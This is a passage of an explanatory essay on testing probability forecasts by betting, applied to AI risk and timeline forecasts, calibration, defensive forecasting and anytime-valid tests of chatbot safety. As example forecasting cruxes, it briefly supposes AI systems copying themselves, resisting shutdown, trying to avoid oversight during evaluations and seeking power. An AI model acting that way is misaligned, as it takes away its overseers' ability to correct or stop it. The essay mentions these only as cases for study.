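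The rule concerns averages, so a coherent forecaster can still know which direction their forecast is more likely to move. Suppose someone who puts the probability of doom at 5% thinks there is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise to 6% next year and a 20% chance that it will fall to 1%. The average is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%, so this person is coherent but will probably become more worried. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI are like this. But people who consider doom unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence arrives, so Carlsmith treats worry that keeps growing as a warning sign.

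A bettor can't necessarily trap a forecaster who breaks the rule into a certain loss. David Lewis argued that this can be done to a forecaster who doesn't update strictly on what they observe, but Vovk points out that the argument assumes the bettor can list everything the forecaster might learn. A weather forecaster who records only "rain" or "dry" also receives data from stations around the world, and no bettor can write down all the possibilities. Vovk proves that any sequence of forecasts, followed by any outcomes, could have come from a coherent forecaster with suitable private information, provided that no forecast rules anything out. So even a forecast that jumps between 1% and 99% every week doesn't prove incoherence. But Skeptic can get very rich by betting against it, which would be very unlikely if the forecaster were coherent.

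### How much movement is too much

Skeptic had to guess the direction of each of the five changes above to profit from them. A simpler strategy makes money from repeated movement without guessing its direction. It comes from a result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) that links how much a forecast moves to how much the forecaster learns.

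They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is sure. In the coin example, uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast moves once, from 25% to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to either 100% or zero, and the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

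This always holds for coherent forecasts. When the forecast changes from p to p′, algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p).

The left side is the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). The right side is the profit from holding 1 − 2p tickets, which has an expected value of zero because the tickets are fairly priced. Expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, however the information arrives.

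The same equation gives Skeptic a strategy. Call the first forecast p₀. If Skeptic always holds (1 − 2p) / [p₀(1 − p₀)] tickets, adding up the profits gives

capital = (sum of squared changes + current p(1 − p)) / (initial p(1 − p)).

Neither term in the numerator can be negative, so Skeptic never goes into debt. Skeptic buys tickets when the forecast is below 50% and sells them when it is above, which amounts to betting that the forecast will move back towards 50%.

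For the forecast that alternates between 5% and 15%, the initial uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and each change adds 0.1² = 0.01. After five changes, the forecast is at 15% and Skeptic's capital is (0.05 + 0.1275) / 0.0475, or about 3.7. By Ville's inequality, the capital would reach that level at most 27% of the time against a coherent forecaster. Most of the 3.7 comes from the forecast ending at 15%. A single change from 5% to 15% would have given 2.9, and Skeptic had only 1.8 after the fourth change, when the forecast was back at 5%. The forecast would have to make 46 round trips for the capital to reach 20 with the forecast ending at 5%.

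Movement around 50% counts for more in absolute terms, and Augenblick and Rabin show that the simple bound is looser than necessary there. For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, a capital of 20 corresponds to a total movement of 5, so the simple bound implies that this much movement happens at most 5% of the time. They prove that the same 5% limit holds for a movement of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests it holds for about 1.31, which corresponds to a capital of about 5.

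The amount a single forecast has moved can't by itself show that it moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a small chance of making one each day. If he never does, a coherent observer's probability that he wins rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the squared changes add up to nearly zero. A forecaster whose probability of doom declines slowly as uneventful years go by shows much the same pattern, and Skeptic's capital under this strategy shrinks as that probability declines.

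Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to real forecasts, which more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable habit. Random error in the reported numbers can cause excess movement, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain 20%. For sporting event prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

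Forecasts tend to move too much when forecasters overreact to news or neglect what they knew before, and too little when they underreact or cling to an earlier opinion. Skeptic needs other strategies for errors that don't involve a pull towards 50%. For example, if a forecaster tends to follow each rise with another, Skeptic can buy after rises.

### AI timelines that moved later and then earlier

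Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, known as timelines, have moved a great deal since 2025. Among the best documented are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier by April 2026 because AI coding had progressed faster than the two forecasters had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that both moved slightly earlier again in August.

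A reversal like this one can't be used to test a median forecast for overreaction, because medians aren't martingales. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of arriving in 2027, 35% in 2031 and 25% in 2050, so that the median is 2031. Once the forecaster learns whether AI arrives in 2027, the median will either move to 2027 or stay at 2031. It can only move earlier, even though the forecaster is coherent. By contrast, the probability of arrival by 2030 is 40% now and will become either 100% or zero, so its expected value is still 40%.

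Expected dates would be martingales, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some limit on the possible dates, any sequence of expected values can be made as likely as one wants. A small chance of a very distant date can balance large movements in the other direction. Probabilities don't have this problem because they stay between 0 and 1.

The test therefore needs the probability of one event by one fixed date. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published three such estimates for the full automation of AI research and development before 2029. Greenblatt put the probability at about 25% at the start of 2025 and lowered it to about 15% that August, explaining that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In April 2026, Greenblatt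 raised it to a bit below 30% after AI systems did better than expected on large software tasks (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*).

Taking the last figure as 29%, the squared changes are 0.01 and 0.0196, and the capital is

(0.0296 + 0.29 × 0.71) / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 1.26.

The two changes are hardly any evidence against Greenblatt. Even a Skeptic who had guessed both correctly would have only 2.2. Greenblatt calls the numbers "pretty reflectively unstable", but it wouldn't be surprising for a coherent forecaster to halve a probability and then double it.

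The Project's medians don't determine a similar series of probabilities for Kokotajlo. Suppose, for illustration, that his probability of general intelligence by the end of 2030 went from 65% to 50%, back to 65% and then to 85%. Skeptic's capital would be 0.93, less than at the start, so a change of direction that looks embarrassing in a list of dates may be unremarkable once the forecasts are expressed as probabilities.

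A forecast that drifts over several years can produce stronger evidence. In 2021, Lifland's views were roughly those of a forecast that gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036. By July 2022 Lifland was at about 20%, after having "badly underestimated" progress on the mathematics and multiple-choice tests that also surprised the tournament's forecasters. In January 2026 Lifland's median was January 2035, which implies about 50% by 2036. A Skeptic who bought tickets in 2021 and held them until then would have multiplied their capital by about 5, and a coherent forecaster would give such a rise a chance of at most about one in five. But that comparison treats transformative AI and artificial general intelligence as the same event, which they are not quite, and nobody picked Lifland or the year 2036 in advance.

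In November 2026 the Project made a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. That probability must now be above 50%, but a Skeptic who bought at 50% can at most double the capital.

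Another figure in the update seems much more damaging. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. Skeptic would have multiplied its capital by more than 25 by staking all of it on that outcome.

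But nobody had named 1.7 as the threshold before METR's estimate came out. The 4% is therefore a p-value, which Jeffreys's rule of thumb converts to a score of only 3 or 4. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. It was right to take the miss seriously, because it concerned the quantity the model was built to predict, but the miss alone doesn't discredit the model.

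All these new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster can lose money on average without having made a mistake. Suppose the next news is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Alarming news raises the forecast for a world without a slowdown to 80%, but it also brings a 50% chance of a slowdown. Reassuring news lowers the forecast to 20% and rules out a slowdown. The correct forecast today is 40%, because two thirds of the worlds without a slowdown are ones with reassuring news. But the average of the next forecasts is 50%, so a Skeptic who simply bought at 40% and sold at the next forecast would profit on average.

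The bet is fair if Skeptic's gain on each ticket is c′(p′ − p), where c′ is the latest probability that the condition will hold. In the example, Skeptic gains 20 cents (0.5 × 40) after alarming news and loses 20 cents after reassuring news, so the average gain is zero. Forecasters who want others to test their conditional forecasts should therefore also publish the probability of the condition.

### Cruxes for forecasters who never revise

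Skeptic can neither gain nor lose by betting on changes in a forecast that stays at 3% every year until 2100. Vovk uses this case in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* to show that Jeffreys's law can fail when outcomes may never become certain. If two forecasters never change their probabilities, Skeptic's capital against each stays at 1, however much they disagree.

Never revising a forecast isn't always a fault, because there may have been no relevant news. Forecasters can be asked in advance what news would matter, so that this can be checked. A crux is a question that will be settled soon and whose answer would change someone's long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% chance and names as a crux whether, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance, and would raise the extinction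 forecast to 17% if it happened and lower it to 2% if it didn't. These forecasts are consistent, since 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%.

The forecaster now has to change the forecast when the crux is settled or let Skeptic profit. If Skeptic suspects that the forecaster will say 5% whatever happens, Skeptic can profit either way by making two conditional bets, one of which will be called off. If the system copies itself, Skeptic bets against extinction at the promised 17%, and the unchanged forecast multiplies Skeptic's capital by 0.95/0.83, or 1.14. If it doesn't, Skeptic bets on extinction at the promised 2%, and the unchanged forecast multiplies the capital by 2.5. In the general case, Vovk's mathematics divides Skeptic's profit into two parts, one from what happened and the other from the difference between the new forecast and what the old one implied. A forecaster may have good reasons for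 such a difference, such as other news that arrived at the same time, but Skeptic shouldn't be able to predict it.

The movement identity also gives a measure of how useful a crux is. If the crux has probability c, and the forecast would move to a if it happens and to b if it doesn't, the expected squared movement is c(1 − c)(a − b)². In the example this is 0.0036, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.0475. By this measure, the forecaster would learn about 8% as much from the crux as from being told whether extinction will happen.

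In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the project that produced the 20% and 0.12% forecasts in the previous section. It looked for cruxes between 11 people worried about AI, all of them domain experts, and 11 unworried people, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median unworried participant spent 80. The worried group's forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but many participants said the discussions hadn't caused their changes. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding.

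Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected one of the top cruxes to close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated a median pair of participants. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen, similar to the invented crux above.

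Coherent forecasters don't expect their own forecasts to drift, but two groups that disagree about how likely the crux is can each expect the other's forecast to move closer to their own, and so expect the gap to close. Suppose the worried group gives the crux a 50% chance and the unworried group gives it 10%. The unworried group's forecast is 0.12%, and it would move to 1% if the crux happened and to about 0.02% if it didn't. Those outcomes average 0.12% using the unworried group's probability for the crux but 0.51% using the worried group's, so the worried group expects the unworried group's forecast to rise.

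A one-point change in the gap between the groups can earn Skeptic very different amounts, depending on which group moves. If news moved the unworried group from 0.12% up to 1.12%, a bet on that change would multiply Skeptic's capital by 9.3. If it moved the worried group from 20% down to 19%, the best bet would multiply the capital by 1.01, and even a fall from 20% to zero would multiply it by only 1.25. Skeptic could therefore test the unworried group quite severely with a crux that happens, but a crux that fails to happen would leave little evidence against either group.

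The two groups' strongest cruxes were also mostly different. The worried participants' cruxes tended to concern whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The unworried participants wanted evidence of lethal technologies or actual attempts by AI to gain power, because theoretical arguments didn't persuade them. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes for either group, so the large swings in timelines may have had little effect on what such people think about extinction. Both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. They differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the unworried group's was 2450, a disagreement that no result from 2030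 is likely to settle.

For both groups, one of the more informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. A bet on this question is easy to settle, but it has the same weakness as paying forecasters to predict one another, because a whole group can change its mind without good reason.

The organisers also didn't know how participants would respond to several cruxes at once. Evidence that AI systems seek power is more likely in a world where they can write and release other AI systems, so the changes in forecast for each crux can't simply be added. In a related Institute project on conditional trees, the questions are arranged in order and forecasters give new probabilities after each answer. In the invented example, suppose an AI system does copy itself. The forecaster then gives a 40% chance that major governments will agree on strict limits, and would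 move from 17% to 8% if they did and to 23% if they didn't. The last column gives the capital of a Skeptic who bought extinction tickets at 5% and held them.

| What happens | Probability | Forecast of extinction | Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system copies itself | 80% | 2% | 0.4 |
| One does, and governments agree on limits | 8% | 8% | 1.6 |
| One does, and governments don't agree | 12% | 23% | 4.6 |

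The forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 5% and the capitals average 1, so the tree is coherent. It also commits the forecaster to large changes within a few years, although extinction stays unresolved until 2100. But a complete tree for ten yes-or-no cruxes and the final event needs 2,047 separate probabilities, so in practice a tree can include only a few questions and has to follow the branches that would change the forecast most.

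## How a forecaster can pass the test without knowledge

Skeptic's failure to make money does not by itself show that Forecaster knows anything about the events. Vovk and colleagues proved that Forecaster can often guarantee this result without such knowledge, using a method they call defensive forecasting.

### Naming a price at which Skeptic can't win

The method works if Forecaster knows how many tickets Skeptic will buy at each possible price. Write S(p) for the number of tickets at price p, with a negative number for selling. Skeptic then gains S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that S is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes Skeptic's stake jump. Forecaster follows three rules:

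- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then holds no tickets and gains nothing.
- If S(p) is positive everywhere, announce 100%. Skeptic pays $1 for tickets that can't pay more than $1.
- If S(p) is negative everywhere, announce 0%. Skeptic gives tickets away.

These rules cover every case, because a continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises, whatever Reality does.

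| Round | Tickets Skeptic will buy at price p | Forecast | Outcome | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × (0.4 − p) | 40% | Happens | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 at any price | 100% | Doesn't happen | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.3 at any price | 0% | Doesn't happen | 0.50 |

The table omits the events because Forecaster doesn't need to know what they are. In the first round, Skeptic thinks the chance is 40%, and Forecaster repeats this opinion. In the second, Forecaster is certain of something false, but Skeptic still loses money because Skeptic had promised to buy at any price.

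A more sensible Skeptic looks for patterns in Forecaster's past errors. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, gives this example of a stake:

S(p) = Σ e^(−C(p − pᵢ)²) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds. Each past error yᵢ − pᵢ counts for more if the forecast pᵢ was close to p, and C determines how close it has to be. Skeptic thus buys at prices where similar forecasts have been too low, and sells where they have been too high. Suppose that forecasts of 30% have been too low by ten points on average, and that equally many forecasts of 50% have been too high by ten points. Forecaster can announce 40%, where the two errors cancel.

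Vovk and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency of ones. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas the running frequency would still have been about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, its forecasts rose, with a pause around 50%. The rule adjusted its forecasts in response to its errors, without any information about what would come next.

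### Calibration without knowledge

Simple tests are even easier to pass. Suppose someone judges a weather forecaster by whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the forecaster can pass by forecasting a 100% chance of rain after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one. Over a year, the average forecast will be within 0.3 percentage points of the actual frequency. A Skeptic who could choose bets freely would ruin this forecaster the first time the weather changed, because tickets on that day's actual outcome would be free.

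Perdomo and Recht describe a similar trick for forecasters who have to name a number that will be higher than the outcome 80% of the time. They can name an absurdly high number four times out of five and an absurdly low one the fifth time. The same trick works for 80% ranges like those in Epoch AI's survey, so a forecaster whose ranges contain the answer exactly 80% of the time may know nothing about the answers.

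Calibration is a stricter test, because the observed frequency must match the forecast separately for each forecast value. A forecaster who never randomises can't be sure of passing it. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast, x. If x is 50% or less, the chance of rain is x + 50%, and otherwise it is 100% − x. No forecast can then match the frequency of rain on the days it is given. For example, it rains on 80% of days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of days with a 70% forecast.

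Dawid gave a simpler version in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) gives a betting strategy for a Skeptic who knows this rule. The strategy doubles Skeptic's capital every day, so within a week it grows to more than 100 times its starting amount.

Unlike the weather, AI risk can change in response to a forecast, because governments can act on it. The earlier example, in which governments act only if the forecast risk is at least 10% and thereby reduce the risk to 2%, has the same structure as Oakes's example.

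Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can make forecasts match frequencies as closely as desired, whatever nature does. To see how randomising helps, suppose Skeptic buys one ticket whenever the forecast is below 50% and sells one otherwise. In Dawid's version, Skeptic gains at least 50 cents a day. Now suppose Forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 50%, and nature must settle the weather before the coin lands. If it rains, Skeptic gains 51 cents when the forecast was 49% and loses 50 cents when it was 50%. If it stays dry, Skeptic loses 49 cents when the forecast was 49% and gains 50 cents when it was 50%. The average gain is half a cent either way, and choosing between 49.9% and 50% reduces it to a twentieth of a cent.

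Vovk and Shafer extended this result from calibration to any betting strategy, provided that Skeptic reveals each round's stakes as a function of the forecast before Forecaster moves. In their version, Forecaster also makes imaginary bets against the randomising device. They show that Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from exceeding the winnings on those bets by more than a tiny percentage. If the device is random, those winnings have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by Ville's inequality. An ignorant Forecaster is therefore about as safe from Skeptic as one who knows the true probabilities.

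This works only if Forecaster gives probabilities to more and more decimal places. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that nature and Skeptic can win if Forecaster always rounds to a fixed number of decimals. But if Forecaster rounds to whole percentages, V'yugin's argument guarantees an average calibration error of only a quarter of a percentage point. An error this small would take a long time to detect, and it would arise only if nature chose outcomes to defeat Forecaster.

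Defensive forecasting avoids randomness by requiring that stakes vary continuously with the forecast. Against Dawid's nature, its forecasts approach 50%, and it rains when they are slightly below and stays dry when they are slightly above. The forecasts are still miscalibrated in the strict sense, but nobody who reads them with limited precision can tell. Vovk and Shafer defend the requirement by arguing that no computer can implement a stake that jumps at exactly 50%. This is true for forecasts with infinitely many decimals, but published forecasts have only a few, so a bettor can tell 49% from 50% and change the stake between them.

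### What a surviving forecaster has shown

If Skeptic fails to make money, then this Skeptic found no profitable pattern. How strongly that supports the forecaster depends on which patterns Skeptic was looking for.

Suppose 100 companies each release an AI system, and ten of the systems cause a serious accident. Forecaster A gives every system a 10% chance of causing one. Forecaster B gives 20 of them a 40% chance, and eight of these cause accidents. B gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and two of these do. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But a regulator with time to inspect only 20 systems would find eight of the dangerous ones by following B. Because A's forecasts are all the same, a regulator relying on them would have to choose at random and would find about two.

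B can discriminate, which means telling dangerous cases from safe ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure this by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened among cases given that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. A and B each have a calibration score of zero, but A's refinement score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and B's is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0244, or about 0.068.

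Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration alone. However, the score can still hide expertise. Suppose a third forecaster, C, sorts the systems exactly as B does but says 80% and 5% instead of 40% and 2.5%. C's Brier score is 0.10, worse than A's, although C's forecasts would be just as useful to the regulator as B's.

C's mistake is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed so far among cases with that forecast lowers the long-run Brier score by the full original calibration score, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern. The new forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated, but a more complicated, randomised procedure also guarantees calibration. Nobody can correct A's forecasts this way, because they don't distinguish between the systems. Someone who knows nothing about AI can therefore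 calibrate a set of forecasts, but can't make them discriminate between cases without information about those cases.

Comparing two forecasters' discrimination can be less clear-cut than in this example. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts whose ranking depends on which of two scoring rules is used, even though both rules reward honest forecasts.

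Defensive forecasting can produce useful forecasts if Skeptic's bets use information about the cases. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) designed a forecaster to pass two kinds of test. One checks whether its errors are related to its own forecasts, and the other checks whether they are related to simple predictions based on data about each case. They compared it with established methods on four real data streams. It had the lowest Brier score on Electricity and Occupancy, roughly tied for best on Airlines, and came within 0.001 of the best on Bank. It ran one simple prediction model, whereas its competitors ran at least 100 each. Its success came from the data used in the tests, so passing such tests shows more than calibration alone does.

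### Tests that are harder to game

One remedy is to let an informed rival bet. If a Skeptic used B's probabilities to bet against A on the 100 systems one after another, the Skeptic's capital would grow to about 16,000, even though A is perfectly calibrated.

The rival must keep those probabilities secret until A has answered, or A can copy them. A can also copy from several rivals at once. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster who sees the forecasts of N rivals first can keep its total logarithmic loss at most ln N above the best rival's. In the betting game, no rival's probabilities can then raise Skeptic's capital above N. With ten rivals the limit is 10, even after a million questions. To test whether forecasters have knowledge of their own, organisers should therefore collect all the answers before publishing any.

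Copying may not matter to people who only want good forecasts, since the copied forecasts are nearly as good as the best rival's. Vovk and Shafer make the related point that if someone fixes a theory's probabilities in advance and no Skeptic can refute them, Forecaster can avoid refutation in the long run only by agreeing with the theory. Surviving a well-informed Skeptic is therefore some evidence of the forecasts' quality, even if the forecaster copied them.

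Skeptic can also refuse to disclose the stakes. The guarantees of both defensive and randomised forecasting depend on Forecaster knowing the stake for each possible forecast, and in the basic game Skeptic chooses the stake only after hearing the forecast. But Forecaster may be able to guess the likely strategies. If there are 20 of them, all continuous, Forecaster can defend against their average. Their average capital then never exceeds 1, so no single strategy's capital can exceed 20. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that in the long run, a forecaster who knows the list of calibration tests can pass all of them, even if the list is infinite. This is less of a worry over a few dozen questions, because capital of 20 would still be strong evidence against Forecaster, and defending against a longer list of strategies gives weaker protection against each one.

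A forecaster who knows every detail of a test may be able to pass it without knowledge of the subject. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents a theorem of Leonid Levin's that for any test in a very broad class, some probability forecast passes whatever happens. But Vovk also argues there that forecasters should in principle agree in advance on how others will test their forecasts. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the rules, such as the questions, the deadlines and the capital Skeptic must reach to discredit the forecaster, but to leave Skeptic free to choose the bets.

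Economists have studied the same problem as a contest between a tester and an expert who may be a fraud. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that use a limited amount of data. If such a test is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, an expert who knows nothing can randomize their forecasts in a way that is also likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

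Stricter conditions can prevent this. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) requires the expert to provide a complete theory before any data arrive, with a probability for every possible next outcome after every possible history. An ignorant expert can still pass a calibration test by building corrections for past errors into the theory, so the tester also has to examine what the theory would have forecast if events had gone differently. A conditional tree is a small version of such a theory. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract that the forecaster can accept or reject. The contract's payments depend on the outcome, but nobody could collect them after extinction.

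None of these remedies makes passing the test proof of knowledge. Passing is stronger evidence when people with relevant information have tried hard to win and the forecaster could not predict their bets. It is therefore weak evidence on AI questions that few informed people have bet on.

### Forecasting without repetition

Defensive forecasting needs earlier cases whose errors it can correct. Shafer (2008), in *What is risk?*, says that getting probabilities right in this way means "describing the past well, not having insight into the future". He therefore replaces the question of whether probabilities are objective or subjective with the more practical question of whether the problem has a repetitive structure, meaning an agreed sequence of similar questions with similar data for answering them. Forecasting tomorrow's rain has this structure. When a problem lacks it, Shafer thinks the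 task is to weigh evidence instead of making probability forecasts.

This limits how people can make good forecasts, but Skeptic can still test the forecasts by betting on a coding test, then a committee vote, then the weather. Forecaster can even defend against those bets if it knows the stakes, but the resulting forecasts won't be useful unless experience with one kind of question helps with the next.

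Shafer suggests weighing evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which he developed from the work of the statistician Arthur Dempster. It lets someone leave part of their belief uncommitted. Shafer gives the example of a witness, Joe, who is reliable with probability 30% and says that Glenn has paid his coffee dues. If Joe is reliable, Glenn paid, but if he isn't, his statement is no evidence either way. The degree of belief is then 30% that Glenn paid and 0% that he didn't, with the other 70% uncommitted. An ordinary probability of 30% that Glenn paid would imply a 70% probability that he didn't, although nobody has given any evidence that he didn't.

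Witnesses can also contradict each other. Suppose Joe says that Glenn paid, Bill says that he didn't, and each is reliable with probability 70%. They can't both be reliable, so we rule out that case, which had probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The remaining 51% is made up of a 21% chance that only Joe is reliable, 21% that only Bill is, and 9% that neither is. Dividing each by 51% gives a belief of 41% that Glenn paid and 41% that he didn't, with 18% uncommitted.

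This calculation requires a judgment of independence. What Joe and Bill said shows that they aren't both reliable, but it must not otherwise help anyone bet against the original probabilities of their reliability. The calculation would be wrong if both had got their information from the same unreliable friend.

Shafer doesn't discuss AI in these talks, but by his criterion the question of AI catastrophe lacks a repetitive structure. There has been no such catastrophe, and people disagree about which earlier cases to compare it with. Forecasters can learn from their errors on narrower questions that do repeat, such as whether a new model will beat the previous one on a given test or try to avoid oversight during an evaluation. Using those results to forecast a catastrophe still requires weighing evidence.

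Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an argument for catastrophe is sound and a 60% chance that an argument against it is. They treat each argument like a witness, and an unsound argument as showing nothing either way. Because the two arguments can't both be sound, the same calculation gives a belief of 15% in catastrophe and 51% in its absence, with 34% uncommitted. If they had to state a single probability, they might split the uncommitted part evenly and say 32%. That number would look as definite as a 32% chance of rain, although about half of it comes from the even split.

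Keeping the uncommitted part separate is more candid, but it doesn't make the inputs reliable. People might estimate Joe's reliability from his earlier statements, but an argument about superhuman AI has no such track record. The 30% and 60% are also judgments about one-off cases, and there may never be an outcome that shows whether they were right. It is also doubtful that the arguments are independent, since arguments on both sides often depend on the same assumptions about how developers will train and use future systems. If one of those assumptions is wrong, both arguments may fail, and the uncommitted part should be larger than 34%.

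## E-values and tests that can stop at any time

Skeptic can also bet against a claim about an AI system. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions in fewer than 1% of conversations. The null hypothesis is the opposite claim, that the chatbot does this in at least 1% of conversations, and Skeptic bets against it. The null hypothesis supplies the probabilities, as Forecaster did before, and each test conversation is a new round. If Skeptic gets rich enough, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and clears the chatbot. The evaluator wants to avoid a Type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. In this example, that would be clearing a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions at least 1% of the time.

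An evaluator can run thousands of test conversations, so evidence is much easier to collect than it is for forecasts of extinction. But the evaluator has to decide when to stop testing.

### How repeated looks spoil a p-value

The traditional approach is to fix the number of trials in advance. If a chatbot fails 1% of the time and the trials are independent, it has a 0.99ⁿ probability of getting through n trials without a failure. This probability first drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who clears only chatbots with no failures in 299 trials will therefore clear such a chatbot less than 5% of the time. No test with a 5% error limit can clear a chatbot sooner, because one that fails 1% of the time has slightly more than a 5% chance of getting through 298 trials without a failure.

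Now suppose the chatbot fails on trial 250. A fixed test that tolerates one failure takes 473 trials, so the evaluator may be tempted to continue to 473. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass either test alone less than 5% of the time. But its chance of passing at least one of them is 7.6%, and this rises to 9.3% if the evaluator is also prepared to go on to 628 trials and tolerate two failures. An evaluator willing to keep extending the test indefinitely is certain to clear the chatbot eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2023).

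A p-value assumes the evaluator would have stopped at that number of trials whatever the results. Even an extension that never takes place can invalidate it. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe a medical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 10%. The researchers tell their boss only that the result is promising, and the boss agrees to pay for 30 more patients. The boss cancels the extension after hearing the actual p-value, but the p-value is no longer valid, because the trial would have grown if the first 50 patients had responded differently.

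In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a reading app that does nothing. The simulated researchers checked the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped if the p-value fell below 5%. They wrongly found an effect in 37.6% of the studies. Repeated checking can cause the same problem when software decides when to stop. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers AI systems that keep revising a program or a proof until a checker's score looks good enough, and shows that testing an ordinary p-value after every revision doesn't control the risk of releasing a wrong answer.

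### A bet that survives failures

Skeptic needs a rival failure rate to bet with. Suppose the evaluator expects the chatbot to fail 0.1% of the time. Skeptic's score on each trial is the likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1%:

- a pass multiplies capital by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
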